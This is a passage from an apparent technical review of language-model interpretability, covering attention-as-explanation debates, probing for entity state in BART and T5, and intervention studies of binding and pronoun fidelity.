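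The weights agreed more closely with a gradient-based measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) when the encoder processed each word separately. Agreement rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65 for film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the problem, because it mixes information from all words into every vector, while the map labels each vector with a single word. The same problem could affect Voita and colleagues' model, because the context passes through six layers of mixing before it reaches the channel. The vector at "heart" contains some information from neighboring words, and the vector at a neighboring word or even a marker may carry the gender of "heart".

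Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion from similar experiments. They found that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is but is not a reliable indicator.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so the trained network might never produce such weights. A fairer test would be to train a complete network to make the same predictions from different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this successfully, but the weights could not change as much as Jain and Wallace's had without affecting the predictions.

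They then tested whether the weights contained useful information by fixing them in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbors. On hospital notes that may indicate diabetes, the network scored 0.753 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.503 with the adversarial ones. On film reviews, the scores were 0.905 and 0.700. On a third task, about anemia, the two sets did equally well. So the original weights had captured some information about which words matter that the adversarial weights mostly lacked.

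They also found that for some tasks a network with equal weights on all words did almost as well as one with learned weights, scoring 0.960 against 0.964 for sorting news articles. Changing weights that a network does not need will not change its output. This helps the case of Voita and colleagues, because their model needs its attention layer. Without it, the decoder has no information about the previous sentence, and translations with feminine pronouns get worse.

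The deeper disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers one explanation among others, so a second map does not refute the first. That is a good defense of a map as a plausible account but a weaker one of it as a faithful account, and they concede that their own results should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful reading.

### Translation, and a decoder that carries the gender itself

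Jain and Wallace did not test translation. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the method to a recurrent model that translates from German to English. For each output word, they shuffled the attention weights, made them equal, or removed the largest one. At least one of these changes left the word unchanged for 68% of function words (such as "the" and "of"), 21% of content words, and 72% of occurrences of "it".

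The weights still affected the output. When the researchers removed attention, no content word stayed the same, and when they kept only the position with the largest weight, 83% did. Function words are less sensitive to such changes because the decoder can often predict them from the words it has just written. A Russian pronoun is a function word, but the preceding words of the same sentence usually don't indicate its gender, so the weights would probably matter more there than the figure for English "it" suggests.

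Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) posed a more direct challenge in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*. They looked for the link between pronoun and antecedent in recurrent models and did not find it. The earlier *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context* (2017) had shown attention patterns for pronouns that seemed to follow the context.

Bawden and colleagues' test uses pairs of sentences such as "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" and "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." "It" must become *la* if the French translation of the first sentence uses *mouches* (feminine), and *le* if it uses *moucherons* (masculine). The model has to give the right version a higher probability than the wrong one, and a model without context scores exactly 50%. Models that encoded the previous sentence separately and translated only the current one did no better.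 The best model, which translated both sentences in succession, reached 72.5%.

The researchers suggest that the decoder itself carried the information. Once a recurrent decoder has written *mouches*, it can keep the gender in its running vector until it writes the pronoun, so no attention weight needs to point to the antecedent. The decoder's memory is what this report calls a bypass, and it explains how a model can resolve a pronoun correctly when its attention map doesn't show the link. Voita and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to their own model's lack of recurrent connections.

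The "flies" example also shows a limit of the Russian model. The model receives the previous sentence only in English, so it cannot determine which of two possible Russian nouns the earlier translation used. It could put all its attention weight on "flies" and still produce the wrong gender.

### Why the map cannot be read in an ordinary transformer

A transformer that receives both sentences as one input has no recurrent memory, but information can travel from the antecedent to the pronoun along many other paths. In a network with six encoder layers and a 20-token input, the information can move to any position or stay where it is in each of the first five layers, then reach "it" in the sixth. This gives $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible routes, without counting the eight heads in every layer. The decoder can also draw on the antecedent directly. A map of one head in one layer, such as the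 well-known one for "animal" and "street", shows a single step of some of these routes.

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, measured how much weight each attention head put on links such as the one between a pronoun and its antecedent. Their smaller model has 144 heads across the encoder and the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention. To test whether these weights affect translation, they set the weight on that link to 0.01 or 0.99 and checked whether the model still preferred the correct German or French pronoun.

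A head's attention to the antecedent did not reliably show whether it influenced the pronoun. In the smaller model, one decoder head attended to the antecedent, and suppressing that attention lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In the larger model, translating into French, several encoder heads linked "it" to its antecedent, but changing their attention weights made no difference. Other heads put little weight on the antecedent, but forcing them to put more there raised accuracy by two or three points.

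The most influential heads connected the pronoun to its antecedent in the earlier translation, which was available to the decoder. The researchers supplied correct earlier translations, so the effect may be weaker when the model has to rely on its own. The gender information came through the output side, as in Bawden and colleagues' recurrent model, a path the Russian model lacks.

Yin and colleagues also compared attention with human judgment by having professional translators mark the words that helped them choose between French pronouns. In an ordinary transformer given joined sentences, the best encoder head put 0.61 of its weight on the marked words, compared with 0.04 if the weights were equal. Yet the model's predictions depended on those words hardly more than on random ones. Hiding the marked words lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 75.1%, and hiding random words lowered it to 76.0%.

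Yin and colleagues then gave a model extra training that rewarded it for putting attention weight on the marked words. After this training, hiding those words lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 55.0%, while hiding random words lowered it to 80.4%. Training, like architecture, can therefore align a model's attention weights with the words it uses, but only when someone designs it to do so.

Analysts can also improve the attention map. A word's contribution depends on its weight and on the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, so a weight of 0.24 on a vector of length 5 contributes more than a weight of 0.67 on a vector of length 1. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for vector length among several repairs, along with the objection that other measures of importance already exist. Another method follows the weights through all layers, and its results agree better with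 the effects of removing words than raw weights do, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The corrected map is a better estimate, but analysts still have to check it with an intervention.

### From reading weights to changing them

Researchers still disagree about whether attention explains a model's output, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 overview which holds that the answer depends heavily on the task. Researchers' methods have changed more than their views. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the failures of visualization led researchers to disable or alter heads and observe the result. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025),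 which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, defends attention maps but also tests them by intervention. It offers the most heavily weighted sentences as a partial explanation, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) supports this caution with results from a language model instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, the average attention weight on that word within the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, so the weights did not distinguish success from failure.

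Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Two models showed no effect on prediction, one seemed to get worse, and in another the gains and losses roughly canceled. Removing such words did harm some of the models, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that the words matter because of what the network computes in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. However, they changed all heads in all layers alike, which could hide the effect of a few heads where the weight is decisive. The weights were decisive in the heads that Mąka and colleagues tested, and some heads in current language models also attend to antecedents.

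### A booking system with one channel

The same design would suit the booking system. One encoder would process the offer of Rosso at eight and Lena at seven, another would process "Book it for four", and the offer could influence the reply only through one attention layer. With eight heads, that layer would produce 32 sets of weights, eight for each word of the request. If the network received both sentences as one input, the encoder alone would produce 192 sets for the same four words, and the decoder would produce 48 more for each word of the reply. Any of these sets could give weight directly to words in the offer.

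A researcher could then swap the weights on "Rosso" and "Lena" at the word "it". If the booking moved to Rosso, the weights would have determined the choice. If it did not, the researcher could repeat the swap at the other three words. If the booking still did not move, few explanations would remain. The main one would be mixing inside the encoder for the offer, where the vector at "Rosso" may already contain much of the information about "Lena". Voita and colleagues did not change the weights in their channel, so their evidence that the highest weight determines the pronoun remains indirect. The experiment would be feasible in their model because of how they connected its parts, not because of a general property of attention.

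The channel is limited to one previous sentence, but in the restaurant dialogue the best evidence that "it" means Rosso is the user's opening question, one turn further back. A designer could feed more turns into the context encoder and keep the single crossing. However, a longer context would be mixed more before the crossing, so we could be less sure that a weight on "Rosso" concerns Rosso alone.

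## Reading the state of entities out of BART and T5

Mixing makes an attention map harder to read, but it could also let a network gather facts about an entity in one place. If the vector at "Rosso" includes information from "at eight" and from a later remark that the table has gone, it may be a small record of Rosso's current state. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to look for such records in two encoder-decoders, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Both are small by current standards.

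Tracking entities is a different task from linking a pronoun to its antecedent, but a booking system needs to do both. A system that links "it" to the restaurant Lena will still fail the user if it hasn't recorded that someone else took Lena's last table.

### A chest, a key and the situations that remain possible

Li and colleagues used dynamic semantics to decide what to look for. This branch of linguistics treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what a listener knows. In this framework, a situation fully specifies the properties and relations of every entity, and an information state is the set of all situations that fit the text so far.

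One of their examples involves a chest, a key and an apple. Three relevant propositions are that the chest contains the key, that the chest contains the apple, and that someone has eaten the apple. With just these three, six of the eight combinations of true and false are possible before the text begins, because an eaten apple can't still be in the chest. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" leaves two. In both, the key is in the chest and the apple isn't, even though the sentence never mentions the apple. They differ only in whether someone has eaten the apple, so that proposition counts as unknown.

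Now the player picks up the key. The chest becomes empty, although no sentence states this, and it would no longer make sense for the player to take an apple out of it next. A network that has to predict the next sentence would do better if its vectors reflected such changes. Training on text alone might therefore produce something like an information state, which is the hypothesis Li and colleagues tested.

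### A probe with three parts

Let $E(x)$ be the encoder's vectors for a text $x$. For any proposition $\phi$, such as "the chest is empty", the information state $I$ assigns a value $I(\phi)$ of true, false or unknown. The probe predicts this value from the vectors.

Its proposition embedder turns the proposition into a vector. It phrases the proposition in English, for instance "the second beaker has 2 red", runs this sentence through the same encoder and averages the result. The localizer selects the positions in the text where the answer might be and averages the vectors there. The classifier then combines the two averages and outputs a truth value. The vectors encode the proposition if

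$$\mathrm{cls}_\theta\big(\mathrm{embed}(\phi),\ \mathrm{loc}(\phi, E(x))\big)=I(\phi),$$

where training sets the numbers $\theta$ in the classifier. The right-hand side is the true state of affairs, which the researchers know from a simulator or from annotations. The condition therefore tests whether the vectors reveal what is the case. It does not test what the network has concluded, which may be something else.

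Li and colleagues deliberately kept the classifier simple and linear, so it can weigh and add up the entries of a vector but can't carry out a chain of instructions by itself.

The researchers used two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers of colored liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventure games with rooms, doors and containers. They first trained BART and T5 to continue such texts, then froze the encoder and trained the probe.

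The localizer for Alchemy selects only the words that first describe a beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". Those words stay the same after a later instruction to drain the beaker, so if the probe reads "empty" from their vectors, the encoder must have passed information from the instruction back to them. A decoder-only model can't pass information backwards, so the probe would have to use vectors from later words.

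### Most entities right, many situations wrong

Li and colleagues counted an entity as correct if the probe got every proposition about it right. In TextWorld, they also scored pairs of entities for relations such as "in". They counted a whole state as correct only if the probe got every proposition about every entity right.

| Percent correct | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
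|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Network without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Rule: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The entity scores are less impressive when compared with the rules in the last two rows, which use no network. In Alchemy, always answering that a beaker still holds what it held at the start is right 62.7% of the time, and T5's vectors add about 13 points to that. In TextWorld they add 15 points to the better of the two rules. Most of the advantage comes from pretraining on general text. T5 without any extra training on Alchemy still got 74.1% of entities right, while a network trained on Alchemy alone did no better than the "nothing has changed" rule.

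Small errors per entity add up quickly. If the probe is right about each of seven beakers with probability 0.755, and its errors are independent, it is right about all seven with probability

$$0.755^7 \approx 0.14,$$

which is almost exactly T5's score. For BART the same calculation gives 13%, well above the actual 7.6%. Part of the difference arises because the errors are uneven. The BART probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6% of those that had. With four unchanged and three changed beakers, the chance of a perfect answer is $0.867^4 \times 0.554^3$, or about 10%. Errors also grew with the length of the story, from 11.3% of beakers after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

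Li and colleagues also tested where in the text the information is encoded. In Alchemy, the probe predicted a beaker's state best from the color word in that beaker's description. From the descriptions of other beakers, it barely beat always guessing the most frequent state. The information was much less localized in TextWorld. When the probe had to predict facts about one entity from the mentions of another, randomly chosen one, T5's score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Either the encoder spreads facts about an entity over the whole text, or a probe can guess many of those facts without reading anything about that entity.

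### Emptying a beaker by hand

None of this shows that the decoder uses the information the probe recovers. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the vectors, a method later researchers call an interchange intervention.

They took an opening description and made two versions of the text, one continuing with an instruction to drain the first beaker completely and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They encoded both, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first version with the corresponding vectors from the second version. No text had produced this combination, but if the vectors work as records of the beakers, it should represent a situation in which both are empty. The decoder should then stop writing instructions that pour from, drain or mix either one.

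| Vectors given to the decoder | T5: instructions that fit two empty beakers | BART |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 37.9% | 20.4% |
| Second beaker drained | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| Mixture | 75.4% | 57.7% |

The edit changed the output in the predicted direction, and by a lot, so the decoder does use these vectors.

The results for the second beaker alone also give some evidence about bypasses. In T5, the share of instructions that treated this beaker as empty rose from 40.8% to 84.5% after the edit, close to the 87.2% for text that actually described draining it. In BART, the share rose from 21.6% to 64.8%, compared with 87.7% for the real text. BART's decoder may normally also draw on the words of the draining instruction itself, which the mixture lacks for the second beaker, or it may cope badly with vectors from two different texts.

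However, the edit did not involve the probe. It replaced whole vectors, including whatever else they contained, so it doesn't show that the decoder relies on the pattern the probe had learned to read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how what a probe reads can differ from what the model relies on. The researchers broke up a probe for true and false statements into smaller components of the network's activity, then switched components off. Choosing components by how active they were, as well as how closely they matched the probe, changed the model's behavior nearly three times as often as choosing by match alone.

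### Who did the work, the network or the probe?

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might learn the task itself and use the vectors only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They used part-of-speech tagging, where a probe predicts from each word's vector whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which tag each word has. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

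On vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were equally good at real tagging:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe memorized nearly everything it was trained to memorize, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe could memorize a considerable amount.

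*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but rejects this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it a single tag, so the control doesn't resemble the task it is supposed to calibrate. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers still disagree, with some recommending simple probes and others recommending whichever probe performs best.

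In Alchemy, Li and colleagues recovered 7.6% of whole states with a linear classifier and 53.5% with a trained BART decoder. The vectors may contain far more than a linear classifier can find. But the encoder's output covers the whole text, including the instructions, so the decoder may also have learned to carry them out itself. The decoder recovered nothing from an encoder with random weights, so it needed the trained encoder. That doesn't show whether it read the states from the encoder's output or worked them out from the encoded instructions.

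Hewitt and Liang's control would not work for pronouns, because every "it" is the same word and would get the same random tag, which any probe could easily learn. Li and colleagues' test, which tries to read one entity's facts from another's mentions, is a better template for such cases. The models passed it clearly on Alchemy but barely on TextWorld.

### Beakers that never changed

Kim and Schuster (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. In their example, three beakers hold 1 green, 2 red and 3 red units. After the instructions "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix.", the first beaker holds 4 brown units, the second still holds 2 red, and the third is empty. Only the first answer requires combining the initial contents with what happened later. The second can be copied from the opening description, and the instruction that empties a beaker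 is often enough to show that it is empty.

In the Alchemy data, 62.7% of the beaker states were unchanged, and another 24.9% were beakers that had held liquid and ended up empty. Only the remaining 12.4% test whether a model tracks state. Kim and Schuster scored these separately and found that the probe was right in 3.1% of them, compared with 86.8% of the unchanged or emptied beakers.

In Li and colleagues' error analysis, whenever the BART probe was wrong about a beaker, it had predicted either that the beaker was unchanged (36.8% of errors) or that it was empty (63.2%). We would expect this pattern from a probe that had only learned to choose between these two answers.

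Even so, answering "empty" correctly sometimes requires resolving a reference. To know that the third beaker was emptied, a reader has to use the opening description to work out which beaker "the last red beaker" refers to. The probe's success with emptied beakers may therefore include some cases where the model resolved a reference, although neither analysis counts them.

Kim and Schuster have similar doubts about the other results. In TextWorld, some facts hold in every game, such as which room the chest of drawers is in. Among the facts that vary, always giving the most common answer from the training games is right 88.5% of the time, which makes 96.9% less impressive. The editing experiment used only instructions that drained a beaker completely, so it shows that the word "drain" changed the beaker's vectors in a way that affected the next instruction, but not that the vectors hold the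 beaker's actual contents. An edit that left two units in a beaker of four would have tested this, since the decoder should then allow draining two units but not four.

So the experiment still establishes that an entity's vectors carry something the decoder uses. What they carry may be as crude as "used up".

### Boxes, tidy rooms and larger models

Kim and Schuster built a test without these shortcuts. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of program code, still listed the right objects in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities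 of Language Models* (2024) extends the comparison to open models. After training on the task, however, a T5 model of the size Li and colleagues had probed was nearly perfect on texts in the format it was trained on.

One variant comes close to pronoun resolution. If Box 2 contains a blue guitar and Box 0 a red one, "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6" refers to the blue guitar, but a reader has to know what is currently in Box 2 to tell. The trained T5 did slightly worse on this variant, and nearly all its errors came from examples with such context-dependent operations.

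The boxes test may be misleading, because it resembles a program more than a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where an object had ended up. People chose the right one of two continuations 79.3% of the time. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well, and two models with around 70 billion made almost no errors. Replacing the objects with invented words changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models weren't relying on knowing that keys tend to be in boxes. All the models had seen some code in training, so the results don't show whether entity tracking requires it.

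Correct answers don't show whether a network keeps a record while it reads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed CodeLlama-13B, a decoder-only model, on the boxes test, at the last word before its answer. A probe for whether an object was in the box in question was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A probe for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts only when it becomes clear which box matters, rather than updating a representation of the world as it reads. The model handles removal by suppressing the removed object's name everywhere, not just for the box it came from, and the researchers could predict errors from this.

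These results come from a decoder-only model, so they don't directly contradict Li and colleagues. But they make it unlikely that most current systems contain anything like a complete information state. A decoder-only booking system may have no organized record of Rosso and Lena at the end of the offer, so a probe applied there could find little. It would be more useful to apply the probe after the user has typed "Book it".

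### Facts in the wrong place

Larger models also contain information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that when a language model describes several people in turn, the vectors at each person's words store facts about that person and a copy of the facts about the previous person. A probe can read both, but to answer a factual question, such as what the tall person is called, the model uses only the facts stored with the person they belong to. The copy does help with other questions, such as who came after Alice.

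If the same happens with restaurants, the vector at "Lena" also contains Rosso's table at eight, because Rosso was mentioned just before. A researcher who found "Rosso" there might conclude that the network had confused the two, even though the copy plays no part in the booking.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a vector is irrelevant. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing certain vectors in the middle layers changed the answer, even though a probe could read little about the count from them.

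When the probe is right and the system is wrong, the network hasn't necessarily lost the answer on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example that carries over to the booking system. Suppose the system gives "Lena" a probability of 0.9 whenever "it" means Lena and 0.6 whenever "it" means Rosso. It always books Lena. A probe on the internal vectors may identify the right restaurant every time, but so can a threshold of 0.75 on the output probability of "Lena". The information reached the output, but the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 was too small to change the booking.

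### Asking a probe about "it"

To find out how the booking system interpreted "Book it for four", a researcher could train a probe on the vector at "it" to output "Rosso" or "Lena". The researcher has to choose this question in advance, and the probe will output one of the two answers even if the network linked "it" to the table at seven, or to nothing. If the system had an explicit memory of the conversation, a person could look up an entry without training a probe.

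The probe also needs labels, which come from people who mark the correct referent of "it" in thousands of conversations, not the referent the network used. The two usually agree, so the probe will score well. But people investigate a booking because something may have gone wrong, and a probe trained on correct answers is hardest to interpret in those cases. If it outputs "Rosso" while the system books Lena, the network may have linked "it" to Rosso and then defaulted to Lena, or the vector may contain clues to the right answer that the network did not use. In the restaurant dialogue, the annotators might not even agree on the label.

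Finally, the probe's errors matter most for rare outcomes. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time for either restaurant, and "it" refers to the less recently mentioned restaurant in 50 of 1,000 conversations. The probe correctly predicts that restaurant in 45 of the 50 and wrongly predicts it in 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of these 140 predictions are right.

The researcher could instead edit the vectors, as Li and colleagues did. A second conversation would contain the same offer, followed by news that Lena is now full. The researcher would copy the vectors for "Lena at seven" from this conversation into the original one. If the system then stopped booking Lena, this would show that those vectors record Lena's availability and that the decoder uses this record. But a system that had matched "it" to Rosso and chosen Lena only as the alternative would also stop booking Lena.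 To learn what "it" referred to, the researcher has to change the link between the pronoun and the restaurant without changing the facts about either restaurant.

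## Inside language models: how entities are retrieved and pronouns chosen

The most detailed evidence about how a network retrieves an entity or chooses a pronoun comes from decoder-only language models, not encoder-decoders. These models keep no record of the referent, but researchers can change which entity a model is about to name without changing the facts in the text.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of short statements, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model has to link Ann to pie and Pete to jam. Researchers call this binding, and a booking system needs it to link Lena to seven o'clock. The study covers nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

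### Running one text with a vector from another

To find out how the models retrieve the answer, the researchers used interchange interventions, as Li and colleagues had done with the beakers. Activation patching is the broader name for replacing a network's internal values during a run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their texts so that each theory of what the vector contains predicts a different answer:

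| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The intervention has four steps:

1. Run the model on the second text and save the vector at the last position in a chosen layer.
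2. Run the model on the original text up to the same layer.
3. Replace the vector at the last position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

If the copied vector doesn't influence the choice, the answer is still "tea". If it encodes the relevant statement's place in the list, which was second, the answer becomes "jam", because Joe's jam is second in the original. If it encodes the name in the question, Ann, the answer becomes "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the model looks up that word and answers "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the last three the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

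In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the last position gathers this information in layers 16 to 18, before the model retrieves the answer. A vector from a later layer would already contain the answer, so copying it would not show how the model retrieved it.

### Position works at the ends of a list and fails in the middle

Earlier studies, some with only two or three statements, had concluded that models retrieve entities by position. With 20 statements, this held only at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from statements close to the right place, so the network seems to encode position approximately, as "around the ninth" rather than "the ninth". The other two mechanisms are more exact and compensate for this imprecision.

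Which of the two mechanisms the model uses depends on word order, because in a decoder-only model information only moves forward. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can take in information about Tim, so the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Tim love?" by matching "Tim" in the question to that information. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. Instead, the vector at "tea" picks up a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when asked the question. Consistent with this account, the models in the experiments relied on the pointer when the answer came first in its statement and on the lexical mechanism when it came last.

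A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" would both lead to the answer "pie". To tell them apart, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the original text. If the copied vector contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It did not do so with this vector, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

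Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked whether information could bypass a blocked path, using a task with a text describing which object is in which box and a question naming one object. When they stopped the last position from attending to the object's name in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to only the token after the name lowered accuracy by one point, while blocking both lowered it to 8%. Some of the information had gone through the token after the name, which they would have missed by testing one path at a time.

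### What "95% agreement" means

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives every statement a score. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the statement at place $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

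The first term is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centered on $i_P$. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each raise the score of a single statement. The width and the last two weights depend on the position in the list, and the researchers fitted all of them to the model's answers after interventions. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

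They compared these probabilities with the model's own using Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The formula averaged 0.95 on Gemma 2 2B. Putting all the probability on the statement at $i_P$ scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all statements as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered the full formula's score to 0.85, further evidence that the positional signal is blurred.

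The 0.95 measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as 95% agreement. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and a formula predicts 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Their similarity is 0.998, although they disagree about which answer is most likely. The researchers also averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of places before fitting. The formula therefore describes how the model tends to answer for a given arrangement of the list, and could be wrong about any particular text.

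### From lists to less tidy text

Real conversations are wordier than these lists. Varying the phrasing of the statements made no difference to the results. The researchers also put filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the statements. The pattern held at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list. The lexical mechanism weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

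Other work supports parts of this account. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies separate components in attention's queries and keys for order and for the name in the question, and tests them by intervention. But training can change how much a model relies on each mechanism. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), text-only models bound objects mainly by position, while models also trained on images mainly matched the content and handled unfamiliar inputs better.

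With only two restaurants on offer, we would expect a booking system to rely mostly on position. "Book the one at seven" is like "Who loves tea?" because each gives the second item in a pair and requires the network to retrieve the first. "Book it" gives neither item, so something else has to determine which restaurant the user means before the network can retrieve anything about it. These experiments don't cover that step.

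### A technician, a customer and one distracting sentence

In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse step, where the referent is known and the model has to choose the pronoun. Their task, which they call pronoun fidelity, is to keep using the pronoun that a text has introduced for a person. Their dataset, RUFF, contains over 5 million short texts built from templates.

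In one example, the first sentence is "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day". A distracting sentence about a customer follows, with the words "she had slept deeply". The model then has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", where the right answer is "they". Two people who tried 600 such texts were each right 99.8% of the time. Adding one distracting sentence lowered the accuracy of the language models in the study by 34 percentage points on average.

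In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. None were reasoning models, and the tests used only "he", "she" and "they". Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 20.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 8 points for OLMo 2 13B to 42 for Llama 3.1 70B.

In the technician example, three possible sources lead to three different pronouns:

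| Source of the pronoun | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Binding: the text called the technician "they" | they |
| Recency: the last pronoun in the text was "she" | she |
| Stereotype: the model associates technicians with "he" | he |

A right answer doesn't show that the model used binding. With one distracting sentence, Qwen2.5 7B was right 90.5% of the time when the answer was "he", 34.5% when it was "she" and 3.7% when it was "they". A model that ignored the text and nearly always wrote "he" would get similar scores. Testing Qwen only on men would make it appear to keep track of people very well.

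### Replacing part of a vector

Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it. To test one source at a time, Trinley and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which copies only part of a vector. Information about a pronoun may be spread over many of the vector's entries, as a direction, so DAS first rotates the vector, rewriting it in new coordinates. It then replaces some of these coordinates with those from another text and rotates the result back.

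For example, suppose each vector has two entries, whose difference encodes the pronoun and whose sum encodes something else. The original text gives (5, 2), with a sum of 7 and a difference of 3. The other text gives (1, 2), with a difference of −1. Combining the original sum of 7 with the other text's difference of −1 gives (3, 4). This changes only the pronoun, even though neither 3 nor 4 appears in either text's vector.

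Real vectors have thousands of entries, and nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. DAS finds them through training, which adjusts the rotation until the replacement changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to replace. The score is the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted pronoun.

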